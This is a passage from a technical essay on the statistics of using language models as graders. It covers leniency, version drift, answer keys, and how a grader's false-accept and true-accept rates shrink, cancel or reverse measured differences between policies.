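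The English essays allow a fairer test because two people marked each one independently. Sunkavalli used one person's marks to sort the essays by quality and the other's as the reference. Graders were still harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, made up of long narratives, showed the reverse.

When a grader's severity depends on the quality of the work, adding a constant to every score cannot fully correct it. With 100 human-scored Portuguese essays as a guide, removing each grader's average error reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 to 160 points. Fitting a straight line between the grader's scores and the human scores reduced it to 154. Most of the error therefore came from disagreement about particular essays rather than overall severity.

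The audit also tested a leaderboard that ranks the graders by how well their scores agree with human scores, and found no reversal of rank beyond what chance could produce. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, but the test could detect only reversals above about 0.11. Students wrote all the essays, so the result does not show whether a severe or lenient grader can reverse the order of two models that it grades.

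### New versions of the same grader

Developers usually release a new version of a model because it is more capable than the last. If capability made graders permissive, newer versions should give higher marks. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and all five differed by more than chance would explain:

| Older grader | Newer grader | Change in average score, of 1,000 |
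|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Two newer versions were more lenient and three were more severe. The Sonnet line shifted in one direction and then reversed. All the models ran on one commercial platform, so changes in how the platform serves them may explain part of the shifts.

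If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its scores would fall by 133 points with no change in its pupils' writing. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same, which would have made such shifts hard to notice. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions reliably detected four of the shifts, while the smallest, between the two Opus versions, needed about 100 essays. This check requires access to the old version, which users can lose, as happened when the provider closed Sonnet 4 to Sunkavalli's account partway through the study.

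### Generous and strict readings of a school lesson

Where a rubric leaves room for interpretation, graders can notice the same things and still give different marks. In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 12 school science units on nine criteria, scoring each from 0 to 3. Two science education experts then read each score and its written justification and marked whether they agreed.

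| Grader | Average score, of 3 | Experts agree with the score | Experts agree with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |

In one lesson, pupils designed a cup that would keep water warm. Claude gave the lesson a 1, partly because it did not explicitly require pupils to explain why their design worked. Gemini gave it a 3, counting the pupils' use of temperature data to revise their models as an opportunity to reason. Such leniency could raise f, but greater strength does not explain it here, because GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, was far closer to Gemini than to Claude.

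The experts' agreement seems to favour the generous graders, but He and colleagues deliberately chose units from programmes with a reputation for high quality. Gemini's average of 2.955 over 108 scores means that it gave fewer than the full three points at most five times. A grader that gave everything full marks would have produced almost the same scores, so the study cannot show whether Gemini would give a poor lesson a low score. The experts also saw each score before judging it, which may have biased them towards it, and their agreement with each other was only fair to moderate.

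Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14 graders that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback for Python programs, so it was not generous on every task.

### What strength adds when the grader has the answer

Graders barely differ when they are given the correct answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna (which also graded the BrowseComp-Plus answers) and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote answers at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Each grader received a rubric containing the official answer and detailed marking criteria where the exam boards had published them.

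The six cheap graders gave average scores between 86.2 and 88.9 percent. Six configurations of the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 averaged between 84.5 and 86.7 percent, so they were about as strict or slightly stricter. Among the cheap graders, differences between answers explained 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2 percent. More reasoning effort changed the average score a grader gave by at most 0.6 points.

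Lin removed the rubric in stages for 12 of the questions to find out which part of it mattered. The table shows the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between graders.

| What the grader received | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Question, official answer and criteria | 0.880 | |
| Question and official answer | 0.888 | +1.6 points of 100 |
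| Question only | 0.628 | +7.4 points of 100 |

The detailed criteria made almost no difference, but without the official answer, scores rose and the graders agreed less. Reasoning effort also began to matter. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks moved 14.3 points away from the full-rubric consensus at low effort, compared with 11.4 at high effort. A grader without the official answer has to be able to solve the problem first. The graders still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves, but they lost most of that separation on questions that needed the official answer.

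Lin had no human marks to compare with the graders' marks. The policies scored between 79 and 93 percent, so there were few wrong answers for a permissive grader to accept. The cheap graders were still capable models, so the experiment does not show how a much smaller grader would do.

Other studies also find that giving the grader the answer key removes most of the inflation. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) gave GPT-5 the correct answers and compared its verdicts with a rule-based check on 70,431 responses to Korean exam questions with whole-number answers. The verdicts matched on 99.31 percent of responses. GPT-5 was too lenient on 351 and too strict on 132. The paper reports no systematic tendency in either direction, although nearly three-quarters of the disagreements were lenient. Together, the disagreements raised measured accuracy by only 0.3 points.

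An answer key can introduce errors. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, graders that rely only on reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. The overly strict grader in *Beyond Case Law* also had the official answer.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentJudgeBench* that seeing the answer key can even make a strong grader slightly worse. Their 3,808 synthetic business tasks required an agent to choose software tools, fill in their inputs and call them in the right order. A program compared each plan with the correct sequence of calls and scored it on four measures. Six graders, from a 20-billion-parameter model to frontier systems, scored the same plans with and without seeing that sequence. A grader's alignment with the program is 100 percent minus the average gap between the grader's scores and the program's.

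On hard requests without the correct sequence, all six graders, regardless of size, had between 77 and 82 percent alignment with the program. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the program could award any fraction of a mark and the graders could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. Across the whole test, seeing the sequence lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suggest that these models relied too heavily on the sequence, but that may not fully explain the drop, since the program scored plans against the same sequence. QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open model, matched the program best when the sequence was available. A more detailed rubric improved alignment by up to 6.5 points for one combination of grader and policy, but reduced alignment on hard requests for another. Like agreement rates, these alignment figures do not show which graders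 were lenient.

### What strength predicts

In *CyclicJudge*, the clearest effect of grader strength is that stronger graders separate the policies' scores more widely. On MT-Bench, the average scores for the best and worst of the five policies differed by only 0.15 points under Qwen and 0.67 under Llama, but by 2.6 to 2.7 under GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. Gemini was the most lenient grader and GPT-5.2 the most severe, yet their gaps were almost the same. In the formula p = f + Jθ, this resembles a slope J that increases with strength and a starting level f that does not track strength. A wide spread does not prove that a grader is accurate, but a grader that gives every policy nearly the same score provides little evidence about which is better.

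Stronger graders are also less affected by irrelevant features. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had eight models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32 percent of its verdicts, while the stronger MiniMax models changed 12 to 15 percent. More accurate models changed fewer verdicts, with a correlation of −0.957 across the eight. But this advantage depends on the task. On the Portuguese essays, premium and cheap graders correlated with human scores about equally well, and in Lin's experiment the answer key left a stronger grader almost no room to improve.

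Leniency depends more on the particular model and its instructions than on how strong the model is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, which compared 60 grader designs, reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5 percent of ambiguous items. Replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one cut the share of errors that were false accepts from 81.3 to 52.4 percent. A researcher can reasonably choose a stronger grader in the hope that it will better tell good answers from bad ones, especially when no answer key exists, but still has to measure, for that model version, prompt and task, whether its scores are too high or too low.

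## What cancels when two policies share a grader

If a grader makes errors at the same rates for two policies, its false-accept rate has no effect on the difference between their scores. The measured difference is still too small, because an imperfect grader gives the better policy only part of the credit for its extra right answers.

### Why the false-accept rate drops out

Call the baseline policy A and the new policy B, with true accuracies θA and θB. If s and f are the same for both, their measured accuracies should be

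pA = f + JθA

pB = f + JθB

Subtracting the first from the second gives

pB − pA = J(θB − θA)

Both scores contain the same f, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the true difference multiplied by J, the grader's discrimination. If J is above zero, the better policy should get the higher score. If J is zero, all policies have the same expected score, and if J is negative, the expected order reverses. Since J is never more than 1, the expected gap is never wider than the true one.

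Suppose that B answers the same questions as A and gets the same results, except that B correctly answers 100 that A got wrong. On those 100 questions, a grader with s = 0.98 and f = 0.30 accepts 98 of B's answers and 30 of A's, so B's total is 68 higher than A's instead of 100 higher.

The inflation itself does not cancel. The difference between the two policies' inflation is

(pB − θB) − (pA − θA) = −(1 − J)(θB − θA)

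The weaker policy gets more undeserved credit, or loses less deserved credit, unless J = 1. A uniform shift would cancel in comparisons, as *aipsy-judge* argues in the passage quoted earlier, but a yes-or-no grader with fixed error rates can't produce one. It could add the same amount to every policy's score only if J = 1, which requires s = 1 and f = 0, and a grader with those rates makes no errors and so adds nothing. A grader that marks on a scale can produce a uniform shift, for instance by adding half a point to every essay.

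### A second policy in the running example

The policy in the running example gets 40 percent of its answers right. Suppose a new policy gets 50 percent right on the same 1,000 questions. The strict grader (s = 0.90, f = 0.05) has a J of 0.85, and the permissive one (s = 0.98, f = 0.30) has a J of 0.68.

| | True value | Strict grader | Permissive grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 40.0% | 39.0% | 57.2% |
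| Policy B | 50.0% | 47.5% | 64.0% |
| Gain in points | 10.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Gain relative to A's score | 25.0% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Reduction in A's error rate | 16.7% | 13.9% | 15.9% |

B scores higher under both graders, but the size of the gain and the ratio between the scores differ. Under the permissive grader, the measured gain is about two-thirds of the true gain in points and less than half of the true relative gain.

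The relative gain suffers more because f returns when a researcher divides by the baseline score:

(pB − pA) / pA = J(θB − θA) / (f + JθA)

If the false-accept rate f were zero, J would cancel and the relative gain would be exact, even if the grader rejected half of all right answers. When f is above zero, false accepts raise the baseline score, so the measured relative gain is too small. The effect is largest for weak policies because more of their answers are wrong and can be falsely accepted. The two graders in *CoMPASS* disagreed about ratios for a similar reason.

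The last row of the table shows the share of the baseline's error that a new method removes, which researchers sometimes report. The permissive grader gives a more accurate estimate of this share than the strict one, because the estimate is exact when s = 1, whatever f is, and the permissive grader accepts nearly every right answer. A grader can therefore be poor for one kind of ratio and adequate for the other.

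The ratio of two gains is the same under any shared grader with J above zero. Suppose a third policy, C, has a true accuracy of 45 percent, so its gain over A is half of B's. The strict grader reports gains of 4.25 points for C and 8.5 for B, and the permissive one reports 3.4 and 6.8. C's gain is half of B's under both, because J multiplies both gains and cancels when one is divided by the other. Similarly, 20 °C is not twice 10 °C when both are converted to Fahrenheit, but a rise of 10 °C is still twice a rise of 5 °C. A researcher who removes parts of a method one at a time can therefore say what share of the gain each part contributes, provided the grader's error rates are the same for every version.

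### What the result implies for BrowseComp-Plus

On BrowseComp-Plus, the new training method raised the small Qwen model's score from 13.25 to 22.77 percent. If the grader, gpt-5.6-luna, had the same error rates on both sets of answers, then, ignoring chance, the true gain was at least 9.5 points and the true score rose by a factor of at least 1.7. Under that assumption, a permissive grader would have made the new method look less effective than it was.

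The lower score also limits how permissive the grader could have been. A grader that accepts right answers at least as often as wrong ones gives every policy a score of at least f, so f was at most about 13 percent here. The ratio is still uncertain. If f were 10 percent, the baseline's score would be 3.25 points above that floor and the new method's would be 12.77 points above it, making the true ratio 3.9. Low scores on a hard test are good evidence against a very permissive grader, but a score of 85 percent on an easier test is consistent with almost any f.

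None of this helps if the grader's error rates differ between the two versions of the model, because that difference can widen, close or reverse the gap between their scores.

### Why pairwise judging is different

A grader that picks the better of two answers produces a single win rate, so there is no second score to subtract and f does not cancel. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula for measured accuracy also applies to win rates if θ is replaced by the share of questions on which people prefer one policy.

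Suppose people prefer B's answer on 40 percent of questions, and the grader picks B on 98 percent of those questions and 30 percent of the rest. B's measured win rate is 57.2 percent, the same number that the permissive grader gave policy A above, but here it puts the wrong policy first. The grader is certain to rank the two policies correctly only if it errs equally often in both directions, so that a true tie is still measured as 50 percent. Randomising which answer comes first removes one cause of unequal errors.

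### The same problem in epidemiology

The same arithmetic applies when epidemiologists use an imperfect test to compare how common a disease is in two groups. If the test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, they call its errors nondifferential misclassification. False positives raise the apparent prevalence in both groups, and the difference between the groups shrinks to J times its true value. The ratio of the two prevalences also moves towards 1, unless the test never gives a false positive.

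Textbooks call this bias towards the null, or towards finding no effect. The reported difference is too small on average, though chance can still push a single study's estimate too high. This holds only for nondifferential errors, which occur at the same rates in both groups. If doctors examine one group more closely than the other, the test's error rates differ between the groups, and the bias can go in either direction.

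### What pairing by item adds

Giving both policies the same questions removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. *AdaPRA* shows the effect of this pairing by itself, because no language model graded the final results. Its agent, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, entered Kaggle data science competitions either alone or with a Claude model reviewing its work along the way. Each entry's score was its percentile on the competition's leaderboard.

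The researchers used a paired permutation test to compare the agent's results with and without the reviewer in each competition. If the reviewer had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. They therefore flipped the signs at random 200,000 times and counted how often the average gain was at least as large as the one observed. On 38 easier competitions, the reviewer raised the agent's best result by an average of 8.2 percentile points, with 25 wins and 11 losses, and random flips produced a gain at least that large less than once in a thousand times. On 54 harder competitions, the average gain was 10.6 points, with 33 wins and 15 losses. A weaker version of the reviewer, which could read files but not run code, raised the result by 2.2 points on the easier competitions, and random flips produced a gain at least that large 27 percent of the time.

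The test uses the scores as given. If a permissive grader had produced them, it would have shrunk the differences before the random flips were applied, and a small p-value would have meant only that the shrunken difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

The variance of the measured difference shows the two effects separately. With n questions, it is

[pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) − 2C] / n

where C is the covariance between the grader's verdicts on the two policies' answers to the same question. Hard questions tend to defeat both policies and easy ones defeat neither, so C is usually positive and pairing reduces the variance. The expected difference, J(θB − θA), contains no C. Pairing therefore makes the estimate more precise without moving it any closer to the true difference.

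A poor grader also reduces the benefit of pairing. If the grader's mistakes on the two answers are independent once their correctness is known, C is J² times the covariance between the policies' true results. When J is 0.21, C is less than a twentieth of that covariance. The benefit could be larger if some questions lead the grader to err in the same direction on both answers, because its verdicts would then be correlated for a reason unrelated to correctness.

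### What low discrimination costs

A grader with s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues found for feedback on Python programs, has a J of 0.21. It would score policies A and B at 83.4 and 85.5 percent, so the true gain of 10 points would appear as 2.1 points.

Detecting such a small gap takes many more questions. The table gives the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. The first count is for an analysis that treats the two runs as independent. The second is for answers analysed in pairs, assuming that the policies' true results have a correlation of 0.5 and that grading mistakes are independent.

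| Grader | J | Measured gain | Questions, runs treated as independent | Questions, paired analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 10.0 points | 385 | 192 |
| Strict | 0.85 | 8.5 points | 529 | 337 |
| Permissive | 0.68 | 6.8 points | 807 | 614 |
| s = 0.96, f = 0.75 | 0.21 | 2.1 points | 4,670 | 4,480 |

If the two policies' runs are treated as independent, the comparison needs about twelve times as many questions with the last grader as with a perfect one. The shrinkage alone would multiply the number by 1/J², or about 23, but the ratio is lower because scores near 85 percent vary less from sample to sample than scores near 50 percent. A paired analysis halves the number of questions needed with a perfect grader but reduces it by only about 4 percent with the last grader, so the ratio rises to about 23.

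The formula guarantees the correct order only on average. With 1,000 questions, independent runs and a true gap of 10 points, the last grader would put the worse policy ahead in about one test in ten, and the permissive grader would do so in about one in a thousand. When a comparison under a low-J grader shows no significant difference, the most likely explanation may be that the test was too small.

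Fiedler shows the same shrinkage in a simulation. The formula would reduce a true difference of 5 points to 1.5 when J is 0.3 for both policies, and raw scores already failed to recover the difference at that value. Fiedler also measured J for two fairly small policies, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the larger models Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as graders. The questions were on mathematics and biology and came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects.

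| Subject and grader | J for Gemma 3 12B | J for Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Only the first row comes close to the assumption of shared error rates, and there a true gap would shrink by about a third. In biology, both graders could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For Mistral Large, the 95 percent interval around J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so it may not have been able to distinguish them at all. Both graders were much larger than Gemma, so a size advantage doesn't guarantee a usable J.

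### When every answer gets full marks

At the extreme, a grader accepts every answer, so its J is 0 and no number of questions will separate two policies. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to this in medicine. Community health workers in Rwanda had submitted questions about patient care, and language models and clinicians answered them. Five model graders and six other clinicians then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

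On the criterion for potential demographic bias, nearly every model grader gave all of the roughly 3,000 responses a perfect score, while the local clinicians saw bias in some of them. Neither GPT-5, which was harsher than the clinicians on 8 of the 11 criteria, nor Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more lenient on 8, detected this kind of bias, so general leniency does not explain the difference. The graders did better on a related criterion, whether a response showed an understanding of the local context.

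If someone used these graders to test whether a new model gave less biased advice than an old one, both would score 5 out of 5. The difference would be zero with almost no variation, which could easily be mistaken for precise evidence that the two models are equally fair. Williams and colleagues also combined the graders into juries by taking weighted averages of their scores, but no set of weights helped on this criterion, because any weighted average of 5s is 5.

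Both policies can also deserve full marks, if the task is too easy for either to fail. The grader's scores look the same whether or not the marks are deserved, so the clinicians' ratings were needed to distinguish the two cases.

### Three graders on the same stored responses

The derivation assumes that the grader treats both policies alike. Researchers can partly check this by having another grader score the same outputs. If the two graders rank the policies differently, and the difference isn't due to chance, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

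Rhodes and Singer ran such a check on seven policies, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.5. They took rules of conduct from public documents such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications for their models, financial regulations and AI transparency laws. The full test covered 397 rules, each with a plain request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. The grader saw the rule, the test prompt and the response, and chose between compliant, marginal and violation, or marked the rule as not tested. A policy's compliance score runs from 0 to 1 and weights mandatory rules more heavily than recommendations.

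Claude Opus 4.5 graded all the responses. Gemini 3.7 Flash then regraded 1,732 of the stored records and GPT-5.4 regraded 940, using the same instructions and responses. None of the three graders was one of the policies.

| Policy | Change under Gemini 3.7 Flash | Change under GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.020 | −0.053 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.045 | −0.090 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.024 | −0.084 |
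| GPT-4o | +0.090 | −0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.058 | −0.104 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.109 | −0.107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.087 | −0.154 |
| *Average* | *+0.037* | *−0.098* |

Rhodes and Singer's test required a score to change by less than 0.05 when the grader changed. All seven policies exceeded that limit under GPT-5.4, and four did under Gemini, so Rhodes and Singer count the test as failed for absolute scores. Gemma 2 9B's score varied the most, differing by 0.216 between the most and least generous graders.

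The ranking changed much less than the scores did. The two replacement graders ranked all seven policies identically. Both differed from Claude Opus 4.5 on only one of the 21 pairs, and the policies in that pair were 0.02 apart. Rhodes and Singer conclude that a user can trust the ranking but should quote any single score with its range across graders.

The same pattern appears in how often GPT-4o broke OpenAI's mandatory rules. Its measured violation rate on 40 test prompts was 22.5, 35.0 or 42.5 percent, depending on the grader. The two Claude models, tested on Anthropic's specification, had rates of at most 7.4 percent under every grader. GPT-4o therefore had the higher rate under all three graders, but its measured rate varied by almost a factor of two.

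The table also suggests that the order stayed the same for a different reason than the one the derivation gives. If each grader had the same error rates for every policy, a change of grader would move policies with similar scores by similar amounts. On the two companies' specifications, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.03 to 0.04 below Gemma 2 9B under the main grader. Yet the Gemini grader lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.087 and raised Gemma's by 0.109. These shifts widened the existing gap, but shifts of the same size in the opposite directions would have reversed the order.

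The gaps changed in both directions. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the gap narrowed by 0.089 under the Gemini grader and widened by 0.054 under GPT-5.4. Some of this change may be chance, because the regraded samples averaged only about 250 and 135 records per policy, respectively.

Graders agreed least on weak policies. The replacement graders gave the same verdict as Claude Opus 4.5 on 82 to 85 percent of the two Claude models' responses, but on only 64 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Rhodes and Singer attribute this to weaker models giving more borderline responses. Changing the grader should therefore shift results more in a test of small models than in a test of strong ones.

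### A change of supervisor in RLAnything

In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also changed the stronger model and reached the same conclusion, but the model they scored was itself a grader. They trained agents to operate a computer and to play a text-based household game. During training, a separate reward model gave each step an agent took +1 if it was useful and −1 if it was a mistake or made no progress. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether their method also improved this reward model.

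A stronger model, the supervisor, judged each step eight times. The majority verdict was treated as correct, and the reward model's accuracy was the share of steps on which it agreed with that verdict. The study compared the untrained reward model with one trained alongside the agent and another trained while the system also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks. It then repeated the measurement with a different supervisor in each setting.

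| Reward model | Computer use, Qwen3-VL-32B | Computer use, OpenCUA-72B | Game, Qwen3-32B | Game, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.0% | 83.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Trained with the agent | 88.7% | 86.2% | 52.4% | 49.8% |
| Trained, with task difficulty adjusted | 91.3% | 89.9% | 56.4% | 52.2% |
| *Total gain in points* | *5.3* | *6.5* | *9.4* | *11.7* |

All four supervisors ranked the versions in the same order. Between the two supervisors in each setting, absolute scores differed by 1.4 to 6.5 points, and total gains differed by 1.2 points in one setting and 2.3 in the other.

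With three versions, we can also check whether the gains keep the same proportions under both supervisors, as they should if a supervisor's errors are unrelated to the version it scores. In the computer task they roughly do, with training alone accounting for 51 percent of the total gain under one supervisor and 43 percent under the other. In the game the shares are 57 and 79 percent, which leaves 43 percent of the gain for adjusting the tasks under the first supervisor but only 21 percent under the second. Differences of a few points may be chance.

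The game results also start from a low level of agreement. Before training, the reward model matched each supervisor's +1 and −1 labels less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. The best version agreed with gpt-oss-20b on only 52.2 percent of steps. The supervisors' labels may have been poor, or the reward model may have had little skill to measure.

Wang and colleagues also kept the same supervisor but changed the agents that produced the steps, using OpenCUA-7B in the computer task and Llama 3.1 8B in the game. The order again stayed the same, with accuracy rising from 84.7 to 89.6 percent in the computer task and from 56.5 to 72.7 percent in the game. This shows that the improvement carries over to other agents' behaviour, but not whether it would hold under another supervisor.

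Programs determined whether the agents completed their tasks, so neither check tested the agents' own accuracy under two graders. The supervisor comparison covers three versions of one reward model in each setting, with two supervisors each.

### When a new grader changes the order

In the panel experiment by Zhu and colleagues, five models graded one another, and some rankings held across graders while others changed. On MT-Bench, the four stronger graders all put Qwen 2.5 7B last and Llama 3.3 70B fourth. They disagreed only about the order of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, whose average scores across the panel were within 0.14 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Qwen gave the policies nearly equal scores, which put them in a different order. On the therapy conversations, all five graders put Qwen last and Llama fourth, and four of them put Claude first.

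This is roughly what we would expect from the cancellation result. Large gaps between weak and strong policies persisted under most changes of grader, but small gaps among the strongest policies did not. A grader that discriminated poorly was unreliable even for large gaps. But the experiment covers only five policies, and the graders' preference for their own answers contributed to the disagreement about the strongest ones.

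Agreement between model graders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they can make the same mistakes. Williams and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of graders scored the Rwandan answers, using Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of model graders averaged 0.51 and pairs of clinicians 0.37, but a model paired with a clinician averaged 0.24. A second model grader is therefore likely to agree with the first one's ranking more often than a clinician would. Neither Rhodes and Singer nor Wang and colleagues checked their graders' rankings by having people score the same outputs.

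Fiedler's mathematics test does have reference labels. The true accuracies of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw scores put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction. If Mistral Large had the same error rates on both policies, either of its two J values for this subject would give a gap of less than 0.2 points in the correct direction. Nearly all of the measured gap therefore came from chance or from the grader treating the two policies differently.

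## When the grader's errors differ between the two policies

The false-accept rate cancels out in a comparison only if the grader accepts wrong answers at the same rate for both policies, and does the same for right answers. If either rate differs between the policies, the measured gap includes an error that does not depend on which policy is more accurate and can be larger than the true gap.

### The formula with separate error rates

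Give each policy its own rates. For policy A, the grader has a true-accept rate sA, a false-accept rate fA and a discrimination JA = sA − fA, and likewise for B. The measured accuracies should then be

pA = fA + JAθA

pB = fB + JBθB

Subtracting the first from the second, and adding and subtracting JAθB, gives

pB − pA = JA(θB − θA) + (fB − fA) + (JB − JA)θB

Since JB − JA equals (sB − sA) − (fB − fA), this becomes

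pB − pA = JA(θB − θA) + (1 − θB)(fB − fA) + θB(sB − sA)

The term JA(θB − θA) is the shrunken gain from before, which we would measure if the grader had the same error rates on B's answers as on A's. The false-accept term, (1 − θB)(fB − fA), is how much B's score rises or falls because the grader accepts B's wrong answers more or less often than A's. It is weighted by the share of B's answers that are wrong, so it matters most when B is weak. The true-accept term, θB(sB − sA), is the corresponding change for right answers, and it matters most when B is strong.

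Neither error term depends on the true gap, so both can be large even when the policies are nearly tied. Adding questions doesn't reduce them.

The comparison can be wrong even when the grader discriminates equally well on both policies. If the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates are both 5 points lower for B than for A, then JA = JB, but B's score is still 5 points too low relative to A's.

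### How large a difference reverses a result

In the running example, a true gain of 10 points measures as 6.8 under the permissive grader (s = 0.98, f = 0.30). Suppose the grader accepts a smaller share of B's wrong answers than of A's, perhaps because B writes short answers whose mistakes are easy to see. Half of B's answers are wrong, so each one-point drop in fB lowers B's score by half a point. The measured gain disappears when fB is 13.6 points below fA, and if fB is lower still, A scores higher despite being the worse policy.

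| True accuracy, A and B | fA | fB | A's score | B's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 30% | 30% | 57.2% | 64.0% | +6.8 |
| 40% and 50% | 30% | 36.4% | 57.2% | 67.2% | +10.0 |
| 40% and 50% | 30% | 16.4% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 0.0 |
| 40% and 50% | 30% | 10% | 57.2% | 54.0% | −3.2 |
| 40% and 40% | 30% | 40% | 57.2% | 63.2% | +6.0 |

In the second row, the measured gap equals the true gap only because extra false accepts for B happen to offset the shrinkage. In the last row, the policies are equally accurate, but B's measured gain is 6 points because the grader accepts B's wrong answers 10 points more often than A's.

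When a grader discriminates poorly, a smaller difference in its error rates can erase or reverse the measured gain. With s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, the same true gain shrinks to 2.1 points, so a false-accept rate 4.2 points lower for B is enough to erase it. A lower false-accept rate for B matters much less with the strict grader, where f = 0.05. Even if that grader rejected all of B's wrong answers, B would lose only 2.5 points of its measured 8.5-point lead. The strict grader could still exaggerate the gain by accepting more of B's wrong answers, or reverse the order by rejecting many more of B's right ones.

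On BrowseComp-Plus, the two versions of the small model scored 13.25 and 22.77 percent. If both versions were right on 10 percent of questions and the grader accepted every right answer, false-accept rates of 3.6 percent for the old version and 14.2 percent for the new one would produce these scores. The grader had the correct answers, which makes such a large difference in false-accept rates unlikely, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

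On a graded scale, the error in the comparison is the grader's bias towards B minus its bias towards A. The earlier tables from *CyclicJudge* give these biases for each grader and policy.

### Two small models with an answer key

Fiedler's experiment with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B directly tests whether a grader's errors cancel, because an answer key shows the true difference between the two policies. Both policies answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. Fiedler removed the final letter from each response and gave the rest to the grader, either Mistral Large or Gemma 4 31B. The grader saw the question but not the correct answer. It had to work through the problem itself, then decide whether the policy's reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. The reference label was whether the policy's chosen letter matched the key.

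Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and computed the scores from the rest. There were 1,290 usable questions in mathematics and 717 in biology. To get confidence intervals, Fiedler resampled the questions 10,000 times, keeping the two policies' answers to each question together.

In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6 percent of the questions and Qwen on 71.8 percent. Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 at 69.9 percent and Qwen at 82.6 percent, and Gemma 4 scored them at 66.7 and 78.2 percent. Both graders scored Gemma 3 too low and Qwen too high, so Gemma 3's true lead of 4.8 points became a deficit of 12.7 points (95 percent interval 7.9 to 17.3) under Mistral Large and 11.5 points (6.3 to 16.5) under Gemma 4.

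In mathematics, where the policies were nearly tied, both graders again scored Gemma 3 lower, by 4.6 points (1.6 to 7.8) under Mistral Large and 3.8 points (0.7 to 7.0) under Gemma 4. All four intervals exclude zero, so a researcher without the answer key would have reported a statistically significant advantage for the wrong policy each time.

Fiedler also tested law and engineering. The calibration questions gave these error rates for all four subjects:

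| Subject and grader | s, Gemma 3 | s, Qwen | f, Gemma 3 | f, Qwen | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 88.7% | 94.7% | 49.1% | 43.1% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 87.8% | 91.9% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 74.6% | 98.8% | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 74.6% | 97.5% | 56.5% | 44.7% | 0.18 | 0.53 |
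| Law, Mistral Large | 86.2% | 84.2% | 72.1% | 65.8% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 76.8% | 85.0% | 37.6% | 36.3% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 70.5% | 65.0% | 36.3% | 20.4% | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 47.5% | 51.2% | 10.9% | 8.5% | 0.37 | 0.43 |

### Which error reversed the order

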